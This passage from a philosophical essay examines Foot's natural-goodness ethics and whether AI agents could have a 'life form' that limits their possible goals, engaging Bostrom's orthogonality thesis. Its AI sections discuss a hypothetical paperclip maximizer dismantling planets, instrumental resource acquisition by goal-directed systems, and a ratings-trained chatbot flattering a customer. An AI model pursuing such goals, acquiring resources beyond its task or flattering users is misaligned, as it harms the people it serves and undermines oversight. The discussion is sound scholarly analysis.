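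Her derivation supports a disposition to treat having made a promise as a serious reason to act on it. She doesn't conclude that people must keep every promise. An unexpected chance to fulfil a lifelong wish might outweigh a trivial promise.

It is easier to accept that human beings need the practice of promising than that each person has to respect it. A society in which nearly everyone keeps their word gets nearly all the benefit, so the need for the practice does not by itself show what is wrong with one careful cheat. Foot can answer, as she does for the wolf, that the standard applies to every member of the kind because it describes how the kind lives. But a person, unlike a wolf, can ask why they should care how their kind lives, so Foot also needs an account of practical reason.

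Schwartz raises a different problem. The theory derives moral norms from facts about human life, and nobody has anything close to a complete account of those facts. He proposes that people instead ask what role a particular practice plays in human life and revise their answers as they learn more. His own inquiry into promising reaches the same conclusion as Foot's, that it is good for human beings to keep promises. Proceeding by inquiry makes the method more usable, but its conclusions are provisional, unlike the verdict on the slow deer.

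### Hursthouse's four ends

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse evaluates social animals by how their traits contribute to four ends: the individual's survival, the continuation of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good of the group. The free-riding wolf may do well by the first three, but it fails to contribute to the good of its group.

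In human beings, a trait can qualify as a virtue by serving different ends on the list. Honesty, for example, helps people cooperate and pass on what they know. It also makes possible close relationships, which are among the things human beings most characteristically enjoy. A trait does not have to serve all four ends on every occasion, any more than a deer's speed has to save it every time.

Hursthouse argues that other animals can't choose how they pursue these ends, but that people can use reason to examine how human beings usually behave and decide to behave differently. People also live in so many ways that no single pattern of work or family life could be the characteristic one. On her view, human beings characteristically live rationally, by doing what they can rightly see that they have reason to do. She can accept that many people often fail to live like this, because her statement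 about human beings, like the one about monarch butterflies, is not a statistic.

Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"* summarises part of a book by the philosopher John Hare. It includes the objection that the four ends cannot explain why some ways of pursuing them are good and others are not. Members of a clan that lives by enslaving its neighbours might have long lives, many children, plenty of pleasure and a loyal, well-organised group. Hursthouse can reply that they are not doing what they can rightly see reason to do. But then a judgement about reasons, rather than the four ends, settles the case.

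### The objection from evolutionary biology

If roots are good because of what they do for an oak, biologists seem to be the right people to ask what a trait is for. Ruth Millikan's theory, which is influential in the philosophy of biology, holds that a trait's function is, roughly, whatever its earlier copies did that explains why the trait still exists. For example, sparrows have mottled brown feathers because ancestors with such feathers were harder for predators to see, so the function of the pattern is camouflage.

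Millum argues that Foot should adopt this account because scientists can test what it implies. In many species of cricket, the male gives the female a packet of food when they mate. The packet might have evolved to nourish his offspring or to make mating last longer. Researchers traced the packet's origins in the cricket family tree and compared its size with the transfer of sperm. They concluded that in most species it evolved to make mating last longer. Foot and Thompson provide no comparable method for settling disputes about function.

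Millum then uses Foot's example of the deer against her. Natural selection does not make deer as fast as possible. Longer legs and less fat would make them faster, but would also leave them with smaller energy reserves or make them take longer to grow up. Selection tends towards the best balance of advantages and disadvantages, and Millum expects the same to be true of virtue.

Millum gives the example of people who farm together. Each does best if the others work while he does not, but if nobody works, they all go hungry. Someone who never keeps promises will soon have no partners, and someone who always keeps them will be exploited. The most successful policy is to keep promises to friends and business partners, but to break them when the other person is a stranger one won't meet again or when nobody will find out. If the well-functioning human being is the one natural selection favours,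 that person is partly honest and partly dishonest, and people could face moral criticism for being kind to strangers. Millum finds this absurd and concludes that calling a person morally good is a different sort of judgement from calling an animal healthy.

Other critics use uglier examples, several of which appear in Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*. Some researchers have proposed that infanticide, rape and hostility to outsiders helped people in the past leave more descendants. If they are right, an evolutionary standard seems to count these behaviors as good human functioning. Other scholars dispute some of this research, but Moosavi thinks Foot's defenders should not rely on those objections being right. Most people do not think the wrongness of cruelty depends on what biologists discover.

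The philosopher William FitzPatrick raises an objection to Foot that applies even to nonhuman animals. Male elephant seals fight for exclusive control of females, and some are injured or killed. The fights have a biological function because they help the winners spread their genes, but they do not seem to be good for the seals. In FitzPatrick's view, the functions of living things ultimately serve the copying of genes. They often benefit the animal too, but they are still functions when they don't.

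FitzPatrick argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* that Foot cannot simply choose a more agreeable idea of function. Any theory of function has to distinguish what a trait is for from what it merely happens to do, even when that effect is useful. The sound of a heartbeat can help a doctor make a diagnosis, but hearts are not for making sounds. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and this history of selection explains the difference. He thinks any distinction that ignores this history is likely to be arbitrary.

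### A life form is not an evolutionary history

Foot had already separated adaptation from function in a footnote. To call a trait an adaptation is to say something about the history of the species, while a trait has a function, in her sense, if it has a place in the life of the species' members at a certain time. Lockhart and Lott illustrate the difference with William Harvey, the 17th-century physician, who wrote that the heart's chief function was to pump blood through the body. He could be right whether hearts had evolved or God had made them.

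In *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, Lott (2012) defends Foot against FitzPatrick. According to Moosavi, Lott agrees that a theory must distinguish functions from useful accidents, but says that the characteristic life cycle can do so without appealing to history. Circulating blood is a function of the heart because animals with hearts depend on it throughout their lives, whereas the sound of the heartbeat is a useful accident because nothing in their life cycle depends on a doctor hearing it.

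The elephant seals are also less of a problem if flourishing means living the characteristic life of one's kind. Moosavi points out that the fights are then not obviously bad for a seal's flourishing, since males characteristically fight for mates. This reply works, but it makes flourishing less attractive as a basis for ethics. A flourishing life in this sense could be short and painful, so a defender of the view would have to say more about human life to give anyone a reason to admire a flourishing one.

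Even Foot's supporters disagree about how far this idea of function belongs to science. Hursthouse (2018), in *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism*, says that Foot and Thompson use the everyday concept of a species, not the specialised one from evolutionary theory. Lockhart and Lott go further and argue that working biologists constantly use Thompson's form of judgement. They examine a paper in *Cell* that reports research in pigs on a protein network supporting the membrane of red blood cells. Even if a disease deformed this network in 99% of domestic pigs, there would be no reason to retract the paper, because it describes how the network is built and what it does in a healthy pig.

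In *Species natures*, Lewens (2020) argues that Foot and Thompson have no good account of what makes one description of a life form true and a competing one false, because they rule out appeals to both statistics and evolutionary history. On his argument, if one person says the human being lives to 60 and another says 110, Foot and Thompson can't use either kind of evidence to settle the disagreement. Lewens suggests that people may have to project life forms onto nature in order to describe it, rather than finding them there.

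Lockhart and Lott reply that both statements about the human lifespan are false, because a life form often allows a range. Sea otters have no blubber and rely for warmth on fur with 600,000 to 1,000,000 hair follicles per square inch. An otter with 900,000 is sound, while one with 100,000 has a defect and would presumably get cold. Biologists learn this by observing otters and working out how they keep warm.

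This is a good answer for otters, because warmth is clearly part of an otter's life and the fur provides it. Observation helps less when members of a kind live in conflicting ways. Human beings keep promises and care for strangers, but they also cheat strangers and go to war with them. An observer could include all of this in a natural history of human beings. Lockhart and Lott set aside the special problems of the human case, so in defending the view they do not specify which of these habits belong in the standard.

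Separating function from history doesn't fully answer Millum either. He could ask what keeping promises now contributes to survival and reproduction, and people might still do best by that measure if they kept most promises and broke a few. Foot's better reply is that human good is not the same as survival and reproduction. Lott and another defender, John Hacker-Wright, add that we cannot learn from empirical science what is naturally good in a human life. Lott's reason is that people characteristically pursue their ends by reasoning about what to do, so understanding how they should live requires practical wisdom. On this view, cruelty is not part of the standard even if it once helped people have more children.

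Moosavi thinks this reply exposes a dilemma. Foot's theory is supposed to show that moral norms are natural and also to agree with considered moral judgement. An evolutionary standard is clearly natural but gives the wrong moral verdicts. A standard that comes from practical reason is likely to give the right verdicts, but then it is unclear why it counts as natural.

Moosavi's solution is to show that the human standard is continuous with standards in the rest of nature. This requires evidence that plants and animals have a flourishing of their own, and that biologists need the idea to understand them. The "organisational" theory of function may support this. It holds that a part's function is what it contributes to keeping the whole organism going. On this theory, a heart's function is to pump blood because doing so sustains the body that keeps the heart alive, whatever the heart's evolutionary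 history. Biology could then support the claim that living things have standards of their own, though the details of human flourishing would remain outside its scope.

### Evaluation by kind

Crane and Sandler (2017), in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, keep much of Foot's theory but reject its central claim that moral goodness is a form of natural goodness. They argue that moral evaluation, natural evaluation and the evaluation of artefacts are all types of evaluation by kind. In each case, a thing's kind helps determine the standard for judging it, but the standards have different sources.

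The standard for a good toaster comes from what its designers and users intend and expect, while the standard for a good oak comes from what oaks need to develop, maintain themselves and reproduce. Moral standards depend on what practical reason can endorse. Crane and Sandler understand the virtues as the traits that best help people to achieve human goods and other worthwhile ends, such as justice and the flourishing of others, in ways that they can rationally endorse. These traits depend partly on what human beings are like and where they live, so facts about the species still matter.

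The same creature can also be judged by more than one standard. People judge a guide dog much as they judge a tool, by how well it does what they want. A guide dog with a mild skin disease could meet that standard even though the disease makes it less healthy as a dog.

This proposal lets Crane and Sandler agree with Millum that a good person and a healthy animal meet different standards. They can still hold, with Foot, that moral judgements state facts and do not merely express the speaker's feelings. But they lose her most distinctive argument. Foot hoped that anyone who accepted that a slow deer is defective would find nothing mysterious in calling a person who cheats defective too. If moral standards have a separate source, the deer is only an analogy, and those standards need their own defence.

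Step 1 would then be true of health but not, as it stands, of moral goodness. A naturalist who took this route would have to base the argument about machine goals on a kind of thing that reasons, whether or not it is a living thing. Crane and Sandler deny that the kinds open to moral evaluation are biological categories, partly because they think there could be non-human moral agents, including artificial ones.

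## Whether an artificial agent has a life form to be judged by

Foot's judgement that a slow deer is defective depends on a sentence such as "deer run fast in order that they escape from predators", which has the form "S's do F in order that G". Step 2 of the naturalist's argument depends on a sentence of the same form about artificial agents.

Some present-day AI models work as coding agents, writing and repairing programs with little help. Someone who observed many of these systems could truthfully write that coding agents run tests in order to find errors, and find errors in order to make the program work. A field guide might similarly say that deer run in order to escape, and escape in order to go on living as deer do. The explanation of the deer's running ends within the deer's own life, whereas the explanation of the agent's testing ends with others, such as a bank that uses the program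 to process its customers' payments. For a coding agent to have a standard of its own, something must supply an end that belongs to the agent.

The noun is also harder to choose for an artificial agent, because the same system is a language model, a coding agent, a company's product and one of thousands of running copies. On Geach's account of "good", the system could be good as one of these things and bad as another.

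The question of what supplies G has four main answers. Nothing might supply it, or the system's makers might. The system might also belong to a new kind with its own standard, or share the human form of life.

### If nothing supplies it

*Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* quotes Foot's definition, on which a living thing's natural goodness depends on how it compares with the life form of its species. Schwartz explains that only living organisms and their parts, characteristics and operations can have natural goodness. So if a language model is not alive, it has no natural defects, whatever it does, just as a stone has none for failing to grow.

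On this answer, step 2 is false, so the argument from life forms to limits on machine goals fails. The paperclip maximizer is neither a good nor a bad specimen of anything. A naturalist can still say that a machine that destroys the human food supply is bad for human beings, as a drought is bad for deer. They can also say that the programmers were reckless, and that recklessness is a defect in human beings. But neither judgement limits which goals the machine could have.

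This answer fits present-day models, which do not feed, grow or reproduce. It may not fit every possible machine, because biologists disagree about what life is. *Artificial Forms of Life* (Sunday Grève, 2023) mentions the proposal that living things are "autopoietic", meaning roughly that they continually produce and maintain themselves. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that no machine could do this. Sunday Grève thinks a silicon robot might meet some versions of the definition, and notes that the idea first appeared in the phrase "autopoietic machine".

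*AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, a New Atlantis essay that draws on Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, describes what might persuade people that a machine was alive. It imagines a colony of robots that spends decades fetching an asteroid for mining. The colony manages its own resources and leaves some members behind to found new colonies. Their "queens" adapt their designs to the new surroundings, and the robots evolve beyond anything their programmers expected. Like an ant colony, such a group could thrive or fail to thrive.

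Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which turns more and more of space into factories, would probably have to do many of the same things. So even if today's chatbots have no life form, the machine people usually have in mind when they discuss the orthogonality thesis might.

### If its makers supply it

A knife can be judged by a standard even though it is not alive, and a machine could be judged in the same way. Foot's theory allows for this. In *Foot Without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt point out that she also ascribed "secondary goodness" to living things that suit human purposes, such as "horses that carry us as we want to be carried". A machine that is not alive would have only secondary goodness.

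The idea that an artefact gets its purpose from outside goes back to Aristotle. In his *Physics*, he holds that a natural thing has an internal source of its characteristic change and rest. An acorn grows into an oak without anyone shaping it. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, someone has to rebuild it.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this distinction to AI. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but nothing in it tends towards answering questions. Designers, trainers and users impose that end on it. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion from Aquinas's version of Aristotle's philosophy. He calls the goal-directedness of AI "teleonomy", a term from biology for behaviour that aims at something because it follows a program. He thinks that even dispositions nobody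 planned for a system to develop still depend on purposes that engineers introduced.

Some machines make the contrast look less sharp. A wind-up toy moves by itself, but only because someone has wound its spring. Cooper argues in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, published in the undergraduate journal *Stance*, that AI agents have moved beyond this and now lie on a spectrum between artefacts and natural things. One of his examples is the xenobot, a tiny robot that researchers built from frog cells and that can reproduce. But xenobots are weak evidence about software, because frog cells are already alive.

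Cooper also discusses what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the "finality argument", which is that an AI can never be fully autonomous because it would have no basis for changing the final goal its creator gave it. Armstrong and Yudkowsky use similar reasoning to argue that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal. But having a fixed goal does not distinguish artefacts from natural things, since an oak does not change its ends either. Aristotle's contrast between them depends on where their ends come from.

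If an artificial agent's purpose comes from its makers, a good coding agent is one that does what its makers and users want. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is then a very bad artefact, because its programmers gave it that goal by mistake. An identical machine would be excellent if its programmers had wanted the universe full of paperclips. A particular machine can be bad by this standard, but the standard does not rule out any goal, because people can want a machine to do almost anything.

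It is often unclear whose purpose should count. Fourie argues that people impose ends on an AI system at different levels, and that these ends can conflict. For example, developers might train a chatbot to get high ratings, a company might use it to sell subscriptions, and a customer might want a frank opinion of a bad novel. If the chatbot praises the novel, it could serve the developers and the company but fail the customer.

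An artefact can also depart from all of these purposes. A horse cannot become a cow, because its form directs how it develops. Fourie argues that artefacts have no such inner principle to keep them to the functions their makers intended. People can put them to new uses, and they can behave in ways nobody foresaw while still working exactly as built. On this view, Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts makes it easier to accept that a machine could have a strange goal.

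Aristotle's philosophy does suggest a limit on a machine's instrumental goals. He calls something "hypothetically" necessary if it is needed for a certain end. Bricks don't have to form a wall, but a house needs bricks or something like them, suitably arranged. Fourie argues that acquiring resources can likewise become necessary for an AI system once people give it a long-term end in a place where resources are scarce, even if no designer wanted it to acquire any. He concludes that people should manage such tendencies as normal features of complex artefacts instead of expecting to remove them like software bugs. Giving systems shorter planning horizons is one way to reduce these tendencies.

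Acquiring resources is not always necessary to an agent in the way that walls are necessary to a house. An agent that already has plenty of computing power can finish an afternoon's work without acquiring more. The argument that agents need to acquire resources works best for ambitious goals with no natural stopping point, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Even then, it explains only why agents with very different final goals might all want means such as steel and electricity, not why their final goals would become more alike.

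Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reject the argument that machines able to make moral decisions are inevitable, so people should make the best of them. They compare these machines to landmines, which countries can have without using them or inventing better ones. They also argue that existing machines are not moral agents, because a machine can choose how to reach the goal its algorithm sets but cannot choose the goal. A chess program aims at winning, a result separate from the player, whereas a person who acts well is also becoming a certain sort of person.

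Writers in the natural-law tradition, which bases ethics on facts about human nature, sometimes add that AI should serve human flourishing instead of whatever people happen to prefer. This may be good advice, but it does not conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because a rule about which goals an AI should have does not limit which goals it could have. If Sison and Redín are right that a machine's goal always comes from outside, that supports Bostrom, since the machine's intelligence would not determine which goal it received.

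### If it belongs to a new kind

A machine might instead belong to a new kind, with its own Aristotelian categoricals. One might be that paperclip maximizers take planets apart to make more paperclips. By that standard, Bostrom's machine would be an excellent member of its kind, and a maximizer that spared the Earth out of pity would have a natural defect, like a wolf that does not join the hunt.

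Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about intelligent aliens. Woodcock (2018) points out in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* that Foot's theory provides no moral norms for rational Martians, because it derives moral norms from the human life form. This seems wrong, since most people would expect norms of honesty and justice to apply to Martians who could reason about what to do much as people can.

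A defender of Foot could say that the same norms apply to every creature that can reason about what to do, including Martians and perhaps capable machines. But Woodcock argues that this turns Foot's theory into a version of Immanuel Kant's ethics, which bases morality on rational agency itself. The norms would no longer depend on facts about how human beings live. A naturalist who wants to limit machine goals might welcome this, but they would then need an argument about reason, and step 2 would be unnecessary.

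Woodcock thinks Foot's defenders would do better to reply that each rational species has its own norms, and that species with similar ways of life will probably have similar norms. Martians who lived by cooperating, for example, would need something like promises. He admits that some aliens might be too different from people for this to hold, and that some might be vicious.

This reply makes Martians less worrying, but not the paperclip maximizer. Foot's case for keeping promises begins with the fact that people depend on one another. A machine far more capable than any human might need people's help at first and later need no one. If norms depend on the life form, we have no reason to expect this machine's norms to include honesty or mercy.

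Calling the maximizer an excellent specimen would not mean that people should tolerate it. A doctor can agree that a tapeworm is healthy and still remove it. But a naturalist who accepts a separate standard for each kind of machine cannot use that standard to rule out capable machines with goals that are terrible for people.

### The first of its kind

It is doubtful whether a completely new machine could have such a standard, because its kind has no established way of life. Woodcock describes a similar puzzle about animals. Meerkats rely on sentinels to call out when they see a predator. The first animals to make these calls were mutants, so they seem to have been defective by the standard of their time, yet a meerkat that does the same thing today is a good one. Every trait now typical of a species raises the same puzzle.

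Defenders of Foot can reply that observers should revise their description of a kind as it changes. An emu with unusually small wings seems defective to someone who thinks of emus as flying birds, but not to someone who knows they have become flightless. It is harder to judge an animal that does something new for its kind, such as the first vervet monkey to make a special call for eagles, than one that does a familiar thing better, such as a meerkat with a louder alarm call. Foot's defenders cannot call a change good just because it helps an animal survive, since they judge an animal by how its own kind lives.

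Observers judging an animal can at least start from the species it came from. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the models before it, but developers usually build a new model to do things that earlier ones could not. If observers instead take the standard from the new model's own behaviour, the model can never fall short, because whatever it does is what its kind does, and so they cannot use the standard to criticise its goal.

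Having many copies of a machine provides a limited standard for judging each one. Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of a model, and one produces gibberish because its file is damaged. Comparing it with the others shows what it should have done. But if the only goal of all ten thousand is to make paperclips, comparing them with one another will not reveal anything wrong with that goal.

Woodcock illustrates the problem with Francis Dolarhyde, the serial killer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, who believes that he is turning into a being greater than a man and that ordinary people matter no more than slugs. Woodcock argues that Foot's defenders cannot easily reply that Dolarhyde is a deluded human being, because they deny that biological facts alone settle what a life form requires, and they allow people to interpret their own kind. If people may do this, Woodcock sees no principled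 way to stop Dolarhyde from interpreting himself as the first member of a new species.

Defenders would answer that people discover life forms by observation and cannot invent them at will. This answer is convincing for Dolarhyde, who has a human body and human parents. A machine that denied being human would have a much stronger case, because its claim would be true.

### Whether training could give it a function

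Selection might provide a standard even for an agent with no established way of life. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its score on some task. On a theory like Millikan's, sparrows' feathers are for camouflage because camouflage is why they spread. Such a theory suggests that the network's parts are for whatever they did that raised the score.

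The philosopher John Basl has developed a theory of this sort in detail. Moosavi sets out Basl's definitions for organisms that cannot feel anything, such as trees, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Something is good for such an organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. The organism has an end if and only if there was selection for that end among individual organisms in the population it descends from. Watering a tree is therefore good for it, whether or not anyone cares about the tree.

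Basl uses this theory against biocentrism in environmental ethics, the view that every living thing matters morally in its own right. This is different from biocentric metaethics, which concerns what value and goals depend on. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of Basl's 2019 book of the same name, Dunnington explains that Basl argues biocentrists must either deny that trees have a good of their own or explain that good by selection. On the second option, corkscrews and computers also have a good of their own, because people selected their parts for a purpose.

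Basl argues that design is, if anything, a clearer source of purpose than natural selection, in answer to a biocentrist who might say that only natural selection counts. If the biocentrist were right, weeds designed by God would have no purposes, which seems absurd. Engineered organisms create another difficulty for this view. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl argues that philosophers must reconsider the line between artefacts and organisms because some things are both. A bacterium designed in a laboratory seems to have as much of a good of its own as any other bacterium.

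Natural selection may also be too broad a test for having interests. Moosavi reports an argument that populations of simple crystals in clay could meet the conditions for natural selection, though nobody thinks a crystal has interests.

Basl accepts that artefacts have a good of their own and concludes that having one isn't enough to make something matter morally. Many other philosophers reject the theory because it implies that artefacts have a good of their own. Moosavi points out that people who say hand-washing is good for a knife usually mean that it helps the knife work well. She argues that biocentrists can exclude knives by using a concept of function that does not reduce to selection or any other causal history, though she admits that this version of the argument achieves less.

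Basl's case for including artefacts seems to extend to trained AI models. Basl counts a designer's choice of parts as selection, so a corkscrew can have an end without descending from a population of ancestors. The same would be true of a network in training. A model that developers trained to predict text would then have predicting text as an end, and a fault that stopped it from doing so would be bad for it.

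None of this limits what the end could be. If developers rewarded a network for every paperclip it made, they would be selecting it for making paperclips, and a network that came to care about justice instead would be defective. The theory also concerns what a thing is for, which may differ from what it pursues. Natural selection favoured reproduction in human beings, but many people decide not to have children, and Foot denies that this is a defect. Naturalists who use selection to set a standard for machines therefore have to accept an account of function that Foot's defenders reject for people.

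### If it shares the human form of life

The remaining possibility is that a machine could come under the human standard by living as people do. Sunday Grève comes closest to defending this. He responds to what he calls the "biological objection", that a mind like a human being's requires life and machines are not alive. He argues that a digital computer in a humanoid body could have whatever a human mind requires, but he takes no position on whether a human mind requires life or whether machines can be alive.

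Sunday Grève's argument depends on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, whereas Thompson's term "life form" refers to the kind an organism belongs to. Sunday Grève interprets a form of life as a pattern of activity, large or small, such as giving orders, telling jokes or translating. On this reading, something that isn't alive could in principle share a form of life.

What happens before and after an action helps determine what the action is. Wittgenstein doubts that a dog trained to howl when it is not in pain would really be pretending, because the rest of a dog's life does not provide the right surroundings. Similarly, a person can hope that a friend will bring them money only because money, friendship and waiting exist. Sunday Grève concludes that the human form of life is so specific that no other known animal shares any part of it. A dog's fear resembles human fear but is not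 a simpler version of it.

He then imagines a different history, in which humanoid robots have always lived among human beings, in roughly equal numbers. They eat, sleep, sweat, grow up and grow old, and perhaps differ from other people only in their brains and nerves. For thousands of years nobody notices the difference, and people develop words such as "intelligent", "conscious" and "alive" and use them for everyone. When someone finally discovers the difference, neither group has a good reason to say the other was never conscious, because they had always used the word for something both groups shared.

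Sunday Grève argues that the words people actually use have a similar history, because people developed them while knowing almost nothing about brains. He concludes that these words should apply to the same kind of robot. He asks readers to imagine that their best friend's head pops open over dinner and turns out to be full of wires. The friend stays calm and starts to explain. He thinks few people would conclude that their friend had never been conscious.

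The philosopher John Searle thought that anyone who discovered that a robot had no brain should stop believing it had a mind and regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Sunday Grève attributes this reaction mostly to an emotional bias towards living things.

A better reason for doubt is that people actually learned the word "conscious" only from creatures with brains, whereas in the imagined history they learn it from both humans and robots. This difference could matter, as the example of gold shows. People had a word for gold long before they had chemistry, but they could still discover that some shiny yellow rocks were not gold, because they differed inside from the samples that people had learned the word from. Sunday Grève replies that the word "conscious" could still apply to something new, which is true but doesn't show that it does. He also allows that people's concepts may be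 flawed, and at times says only that machines can "probably" meet the requirements for a human mind.

Sunday Grève's standard is also very demanding. He admits that a superhuman robot would seem to fall short of it, because sharing the human form of life involves human limits on memory and speed. Present-day chatbots translate, make up stories and solve arithmetic problems, all of which are on Wittgenstein's list of examples. But if the surroundings matter as much as they do for the dog, doing these things in a conversation is not enough to share the human form of life. Sunday Grève grants that people may seem much more likely to build machines, such as care robots, whose forms of life closely resemble the human one without being the same. But he thinks that the demand for new technology and the enhancement of human beings are bringing human and machine forms of life closer together.

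Sunday Grève concludes only that a robot that met the standard would have a human kind of mind. A follower of Foot could add that human moral norms would apply to it, arguing that whatever lives as human beings do needs what human beings need, including promises that people keep. This is plausible for the robots in Sunday Grève's story, who marry, trade and grow old with everyone else. But the argument requires that something can have the human life form without belonging to the human species, which Thompson's account does not obviously allow.

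Even then, the robot could have bad goals. Human beings share the human form of life completely, and some of them are swindlers and murderers. If promise-breaking is a defect in people, it would be a defect in the robot too, but that would not stop the robot from breaking promises or make it bad at planning. The robot probably couldn't have a single final goal, though, because hope, friendship and grief are parts of the human pattern, and a machine that cared only about paperclips could at most imitate them. So the paperclip maximizer could not share the human form of life, but it could still exist and be highly capable.

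The table sets out what each answer implies for the paperclip maximizer.

| What supplies the standard | What a good machine would be | Verdict on a paperclip maximizer | Limit on possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | There is no such standard | Neither good nor defective | None |
| Its makers and users | One that does what they want | Bad if they made a mistake, good if they wanted it | None |
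| Its own new kind | One that lives as its kind does, or does what selection favoured | Possibly an excellent specimen | None |
| The human form of life | One that meets the standard for human beings, if that standard applies | Outside the standard, because it does not live as people do | Only for machines that live as people do |

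## Whether reasoning well requires good ends

Step 3 of the naturalist's argument is that reasoning well about what to do includes having good ends. Foot rejected this claim before defending a version of it in *Natural Goodness*. Her reasons for changing her mind help show how much the claim implies about what an agent can do.

### Foot's two reversals

In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot argued that everyone has reason to be just because justice generally benefits the just person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compared the virtues to sound limbs, which people need for almost anything they might want to do. People need the virtues too, because they live among others who can help or hinder them. The argument had difficulty with the "tight corner", in which a person stands to lose a great deal by being just, perhaps their life. Foot first replied that people should consider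 the value of a just disposition, not what someone loses by a single just act. She later cited the tight corner as a reason for giving up the view.

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot attacked the idea that moral rules are categorical imperatives, which most moral philosophers thought Kant had established. A hypothetical imperative gives people a reason to act only if they have a certain purpose. For example, someone ought to buy a ticket to New York only if they want to go there. A categorical imperative gives them a reason whatever they want. Moral rules sound categorical, but Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette do too. "You should not discuss money" has no "if" in it, and a guest who discusses money is rude even if he doesn't care about manners. It does not follow that he has any reason to stop. Foot thought the same was true of morality. A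 man who sees no point in being moral "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

Foot's amoral man resembles the paperclip maximizer in that both can follow a moral argument but have no purpose that would give them a reason to act on it. The main difference is in how they treat their own interests. In 1972 Foot still thought it irrational to ignore one's own interests, whatever one wanted, so a machine that would melt itself down to make a few more paperclips might count as irrational, if it has interests at all.

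In a 2002 interview that Voorhoeve published as *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot called the 1972 article "notorious" and credited her friend Warren Quinn with showing her what was wrong with it. Quinn had asked why practical rationality would be so important if it could be rational to do despicable things. If rationality consists only in satisfying one's desires efficiently, then it requires people with cruel desires to be efficiently cruel. It is then hard to see why rationality should have any special authority, though philosophers tend to treat it as a master virtue that settles what to do.

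Foot concluded that "rationality must pass the test of morality". She thought philosophers had worked in the wrong order, starting with a theory of rationality, usually about satisfying desires, and then trying to prove that great self-sacrifice could be rational. Her example was a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS. The Nazis condemned him to death, and he wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. If a theory cast doubt on whether his choice was rational, Foot thought the theory was at fault.

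Foot also argued that people already accept a standard of rationality that goes beyond what a person cares about. She gave Voorhoeve the example of a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Perhaps he cares about being well dressed at 40 but not about being healthy. Most people would call this silly, even though he isn't neglecting anything he wants. She challenged Voorhoeve to give a reason for counting prudence as part of rationality that didn't also apply to justice and charity. Her own reason was that human beings need all three. They also need to be good at finding means to their ends, so she counted that skill as part of practical rationality too.

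This argument works well against anyone who thinks imprudence is irrational and cruelty is not. It has less force against someone who accepts that neither is irrational. Bostrom can accept this because his thesis does not depend on the word "rational". In the planner described earlier, even concern for the future comes from the utility function. A planner whose function gave no weight to anything after Friday would not be mistaken about how to achieve its goals.

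Quinn's question of whether efficient cruelty deserves to be called rational is also compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since the question would be pointless if efficient cruelty were impossible. Voorhoeve asked Foot about the "cool calculating man" of her earlier work, who cares nothing for morality and never will. She granted that "irrational" might not be quite the word for him, but insisted that he was defective because he failed to recognise and act on something that was a reason. Although she had changed her mind about what was wrong with him, her view of his ability to calculate was the same.

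### The rational wolf

Foot's later view makes the standard of good reasoning depend on the reasoner's life form. The philosopher John McDowell questioned this kind of view in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), with a story about a wolf that acquires reason. An ordinary wolf hunts with the pack without asking why, but a rational wolf can consider alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and still taking its share of the kill. It can agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in.

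"Wolves need to cooperate" does not logically imply that this wolf needs to, just as "human beings have 32 teeth" does not imply that a particular human being has 32 teeth. The wolf is therefore not compelled by logic to give way. McDowell's point was that facts about a species do not by themselves determine what a creature with reason should do. In a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, he writes that reason "enables and even obliges us to step back" from our nature as animals. He was not recommending selfishness, since he thought that a proper upbringing enables people to see what virtue requires.

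Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that McDowell treats two questions as one. If a friend helped someone get a job, and this is a conclusive reason to thank the friend, that settles whether to thank them. A separate question is why such help is a reason for gratitude, and Foot answers it by saying what human beings need to get on well together. In her theory, the human life form explains why something is a reason without being a further reason for anyone to act. So she doesn't have to tell people to be grateful on the grounds that human beings need gratitude.

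They compare this with logic. A person can draw a valid inference without being able to prove it valid, and the rules of logic still apply to them. If people needed a further reason before accepting any standard of reasoning, they would need another standard to assess that reason, and so on endlessly.

This is a good defence of Foot's account of what reasoning well is. But it doesn't stop the wolf from sitting out the hunt, and Hlobil and Nieswandt don't claim that it does. They say that people with no motive to be moral are irrational on Foot's view, and that people sometimes knowingly act irrationally. They conclude that a theory of good reasoning need not be able to change everyone's motives. The same would be true of machines. A paperclip maximizer could accept everything in *Natural Goodness*, agree that it reasoned badly, and keep making paperclips.

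### Intelligent lions

Levy doubts that natural goodness can give even human beings reasons to act. He points out that many things have functions and so can be defective. A plague virus is defective if it fails to cause the vomiting and diarrhoea by which it spreads, but nobody has a reason to help it. A chisel is defective if its steel is too soft, but a carpenter has a reason to choose a better one only because he wants to cut wood with it. His reason is hypothetical, and by 2001 Foot wanted moral reasons to be more than hypothetical.

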